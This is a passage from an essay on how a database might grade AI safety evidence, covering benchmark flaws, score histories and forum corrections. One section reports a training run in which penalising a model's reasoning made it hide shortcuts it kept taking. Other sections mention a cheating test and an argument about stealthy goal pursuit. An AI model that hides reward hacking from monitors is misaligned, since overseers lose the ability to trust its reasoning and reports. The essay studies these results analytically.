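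Inconsistency is more troubling when the model stays the same. Bean and colleagues note that small changes in wording can change a model's answers. Results also vary between attempts at the same task. OpenAI chose 138 tasks for its audit because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. If two papers report different results for the same model, the cause could be the wording, the tools, chance or an unannounced update by the company. A database can separate these explanations only if it stores the prompts and settings.

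### Indirectness

Researchers who want to know how training affects the most capable models often have to rely on indirect evidence from small ones, because few people outside AI companies can train a frontier model. A small model might be easier to steer than a large one or less able to hide what it does, so its results could overstate or understate the effect in a frontier model. Graders should lower the rating for this indirectness, then raise it somewhat if the same effect appears in models of several sizes, and more if it appears in a frontier model.

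Benchmarks can also test real-world ability only indirectly. In 40.7% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, at least some tasks were artificial, such as answering questions about invented conversations. Even realistic tasks may not cover everything a job involves. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that high scores on the Remote Labor Index would not mean that AI could automate whole professions, because each project is fairly self-contained. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

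Some indirect claims come from the people who report a result. Cawley (2026) covers what appears to be the same Gray Swan test in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, a headline that extends the finding to higher-stakes situations. The broader claim may well be true, but it is an inference from the test, so a database should store it as a separate claim linked to the score.

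### Imprecision

Gray Swan's test of cheating has 25 scenarios, and each variant runs five times. Both percentages above would fit 250 runs per model, with GPT-6.2 Astra cheating in two and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 157. If the 250 runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% would be about 0.1% to 2.9%.

Repeated runs of one scenario aren't independent. If a model always behaved the same way within a scenario, there would be only 25 separate observations, one per scenario. A model that never cheated in these runs could still have a true cheating rate of up to about 11%. More repeats would show how much a model's behavior varies within these scenarios, but finding out how it behaves elsewhere would require more scenarios.

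GRADE's rule of thumb of about 400 events doesn't help with the Remote Labor Index, which has only 240 projects, so no agent could produce 400 successes. Yet a rise from 6 successes to 99 is far too large to be luck. If one model completes five projects and another six, however, their order on the leaderboard means almost nothing. A database could calculate an interval for every score if it stored the counts, but these can be hard to establish. Mazeika and colleagues say they score agents on a private set of 230 projects, while the published percentages fit whole numbers out of 240.

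### Publication bias

Researchers register many medical trials in advance, so a reviewer can look for trials that never reported a result. AI companies run many tests internally, and a database can't list the ones nobody mentions. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* scores Google's disclosures item by item, including whether the company names the program that collects its training data from the web. Such scores measure how open a company is, but they don't reveal the missing results.

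The direction of the bias from withheld results is also uncertain. A company might withhold a result because it makes a model look unsafe, or because publishing it would help people misuse the model, so a grader who assumed that all withheld results were bad would be guessing.

A program could detect some missing results from public reports. If a company reported a benchmark for three models but not for the fourth, the program could mark the missing score, but it couldn't tell why the company left it out. OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified and explained its reasons. Without that announcement, the missing score would have looked the same as a hidden bad result.

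### A score that rose from 2.5% to 41.3%

A finding about the best AI agents can become misleading within months while remaining a correct account of what researchers found. These are the best published scores on the Remote Labor Index:

| When | Best score | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | Manus |
| Before July 2026 | 4.17% | Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork |
| July 2026 | 15.8% | Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code |
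| November 2026 | 41.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 |

"AI agents can complete 2.5% of freelance projects" was a fair summary in October 2025, but it would be a bad record because it has no date, so a later reader couldn't tell that it might be outdated. A better record would be "In October 2025, the best agent tested, Manus, completed 2.5% of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index". Later results can't make that untrue, and a program can compare it with newer scores. Using the present tense would overgeneralize the result, as it did in the medical summaries that claimed more than their studies showed.

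General descriptions go out of date in the same way. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *Remote Labor Index*, still described current scores as "in the low single-digit percentages" on 18 November 2026, nine days after Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the 41.3% score. A database should generate such descriptions from its dated records whenever a user asks.

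Even the July score has two published values. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1% on 6 July, whereas the Center for AI Safety's page now shows 15.8%. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. The first figure fits 35 successes out of 218, and the second fits 38 out of 240, so graders may have assessed the remaining projects later. Each record needs both the date of the result and the date it was copied, or one of the two scores will look like an extraction error.

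The rise also reflects changes in the test setup as well as progress in the models. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours and access to more than 30 professional programs, and added a second agent to criticise the work. It allowed $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others, because Fable 5 costs more to run. A record of the 41.3% needs to include these details and who graded the work before it is compared with the earlier scores.

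### When a benchmark loses its value

SWE-bench Verified shows how one discovery can affect many claims. OpenAI found that models had seen some of the benchmark's tasks in training. It also audited 138 tasks, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the description never gave, so they rejected working programs.

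The 59.4% figure is also easy to record wrongly, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed. It represents 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If a model could solve none of these without having seen the answers, the highest score it could get honestly would be about 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. A reader might have attributed the slowing progress to limits in the models' abilities when it may have been caused by the test.

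A database that linked claims to the benchmark could flag those that need rechecking, much as it would flag results that include a retracted trial. The claims in this example are invented.

| Claim | Link to the benchmark | What the database should do |
|---|---|---|
| Model A scored 80% | Reports a score | Keep the number and add a warning |
| Model A repairs software better than model B | Relies on the scores | Suspend the grade until someone reviews it |
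| Model B can't work on software without supervision, so a certain safeguard can wait | Relies on the claim above | Alert whoever uses the claim |
| Some models have memorised public test answers | Studies the benchmark itself | Leave unchanged |

The last row shows why the links need types. A program that flagged everything connected to SWE-bench Verified would also cast doubt on the research that exposed its flaws. A flagged claim also shouldn't be treated as false, since model A may really be better than model B, and other tests may confirm it.

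In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The best score on the public tasks had reached 80.3%. If only about 70% of them are sound, the top-scoring model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the set. Some of the broken tasks have tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution. In a database, the withdrawal would trigger a second round of flags, including on claims that people had moved to SWE-Bench Pro on OpenAI's advice.

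The links would also have to identify the exact version. The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks and the Verified set has 500, of which Epoch AI runs 484. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the group significantly upgraded its test setup in February 2026, so its earlier and later scores may not be comparable. Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed". This matters because OpenAI makes some of the models the benchmark ranks, so OpenAI's verdict alone would have come from an interested party.

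### The 61% fall that wasn't a fall in cheating

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether the model is taking shortcuts, such as passing tests without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached this written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a LessWrong thread, quotes the figures from Google's full safety report.

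| Field | Wrong record | Right record |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | A penalty reduced shortcuts by 61% | While a penalty reached its reasoning, the model wrote less about shortcuts but showed more signs of taking them |
| Model | Gemini 4 Argon | A model in a small training run, not part of any production model |
| Words about shortcuts | Not recorded | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Not recorded | Up 26% |
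| Shortcuts that the model didn't mention | Not recorded | From 11.2% to 36.4% of all shortcuts |
| Comparison | None | A similar run with the reasoning hidden from the penalty, where mentions stayed roughly level |
| Date | October 2026 | Report published October 2026 |

The number in the wrong record comes from a real document, but the record shows a fall in shortcuts when they probably increased. A user searching for ways to stop models from cheating might find the penalty near the top of the results.

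A summary can be wrong in less obvious ways. It would be natural to write that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but that figure counts words, not shortcuts. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, of which it mentioned 88.8 and hid 11.2. If the 26% rise in signs reflects an equal rise in shortcuts, it took 126 at the end and hid 36.4% of them:

hidden: 126 × 0.364 = 46

mentioned: 126 − 46 = 80

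On these assumptions, the hidden shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while the openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%. An extractor could also misread the 36.4% as a share of all tasks, which would greatly exaggerate the problem if the model took shortcuts on only a few.

The record therefore has to keep the three measurements together and include the denominator for each percentage. If an extractor split them into separate claims, as extractors usually do with prose, the 61% could be cited without that context.

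### Arguments have premises instead of effect sizes

Many important claims in AI safety are conclusions of arguments. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to do severe harm by secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. In simplified form, the argument has three premises:

1. To do that kind of harm, a model would have to be good at acting stealthily and at understanding its own situation.
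2. The company's tests would reveal these abilities if the model had them.
3. The model did poorly on the tests.

The first premise is a judgement about what harm requires, and no test of Gemini 2.5 Pro could settle it. The second is a claim about construct validity and how hard the testers tried. Only the third is an experimental result, and it stops applying when the company releases another model.

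A record of the argument should store each premise separately, note whether it is a measurement, a definition or a prediction, and link it to the conclusion. The effect size field should stay empty. Each objection should be linked to the premise it applies to. For example, if someone shows that a model can do harm without being stealthy, the first premise is false, but the test results still hold.

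If a reader is 90% sure of each of an argument's three premises, the chance that all three are true is at least 70%, and 73% if they are independent (0.9³). The probability of the conclusion can differ, because a model might be harmless for some other reason even if a premise is false. The 90% is also only that reader's opinion. A database that supplied default probabilities and displayed "73%" would make the argument look as if its strength had been measured, much as the Longterm Wiki did with its percentages for safety methods.

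Giving an argument a GRADE level would also overstate what is known, because the levels describe confidence in an estimate and an argument doesn't contain one. A database can't use the number of supporters instead, since ten posts that repeat an argument don't add a premise. More modest labels would be safer, such as "rests on an untested prediction" or "has an unanswered objection". Even a lack of objections is little support for an argument that nobody has examined.

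### Corrections in the comments

On a forum, the correction to a claim may appear months later in the discussion below it. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique*, one user wrote that Gemini seemed to show its authentic reasoning, judging from an announcement, but that the documentation had nothing definitive. About two months later, after reading more of Gemini's reasoning, the same user reported a "strong impression" that users saw only summaries.

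An extractor that read the page before the second comment appeared would have stored only the first. One that read it later could mistakenly record as fact that Gemini's reasoning is summarised, when the user had only replaced one untested impression with another. The record should keep both comments, link the second to the first, and mark the original claim as withdrawn by the user.

Comments can also contain new evidence. In the same discussion, another user tested whether a small open model, Qwen3-4B, would follow the post's instructions about its reasoning. The model didn't really follow them, but didn't completely ignore them either. An extractor that reads only the main post would miss this small experiment.

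A forum record therefore needs some fields that a journal record can do without:

- the author and a link to the individual comment, not just to the page;
- whether the author is reporting a test, quoting someone else or giving an impression;
- the version of the post, because authors can edit it;
- the replies, with a label for those that correct or dispute the claim;
- the date of the last check for new replies.

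Dates also need care, because LessWrong shows a comment's age in forms such as "25d" or "3mo". An extractor has to convert the age to a calendar date when it copies the page, or the recorded age will become outdated.

When a comment quotes another document, the record should point to the original. The figures in Cheng's comment come from Google's experiment, so they should carry that experiment's grade, not a forum comment's. Votes should not affect either grade, because readers may upvote a comment for being funny or confirming what they already believed.

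### Are weak grades better than none?

One could conclude that nobody should grade AI safety evidence yet. The benchmarks are often poorly defined, the experiments are often small, and the arguments often can't be expressed as estimates, so a neat scale would hide how little the graders know. Experts disagree about trials of ordinary medicines, and they would probably disagree more about AI safety evidence.

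The best reply is that people grade the evidence anyway. A literature reviewer who gives one experiment two paragraphs and another half a sentence has judged their importance, and the reader can't see why. If a database instead displays the grade "low: one small model, one run", a reader can check both reasons and dispute them. Someone who thinks small models are a good guide to large ones can disregard the first reason.

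Epoch AI already grades benchmarks this way. In October 2026, it finished reviews that rated one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and found too little information to rate four others (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). This third verdict is useful because it separates benchmarks that outsiders can't assess from those with known faults. The Remote Labor Index received it, which is a reason to be careful about what its scores represent, but not to ignore them.

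This reply works only if the grade and its reasons stay together. If another program copies "low" into a table without the explanation, readers can no longer dispute it. The reply is also weaker if nearly everything gets the same grade. Under strict GRADE rules, most training experiments in AI safety would probably get a low or very low grade, so the label would not help a user find the better ones. Answers to narrower questions would help more, such as how many models the researchers tested and whether anyone outside the company repeated the result.

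Evidence with a weak grade can still be enough to act on. Google's training run would get a low rating as evidence for the general claim that penalising a model's reasoning teaches it to hide shortcuts, but Dragan and Popa use it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise its models' reasoning. If the claim is right, such a penalty would make the models harder to monitor, so a developer could reasonably avoid it on weak evidence. GRADE separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of a recommendation, and a claim database should store them in different fields.
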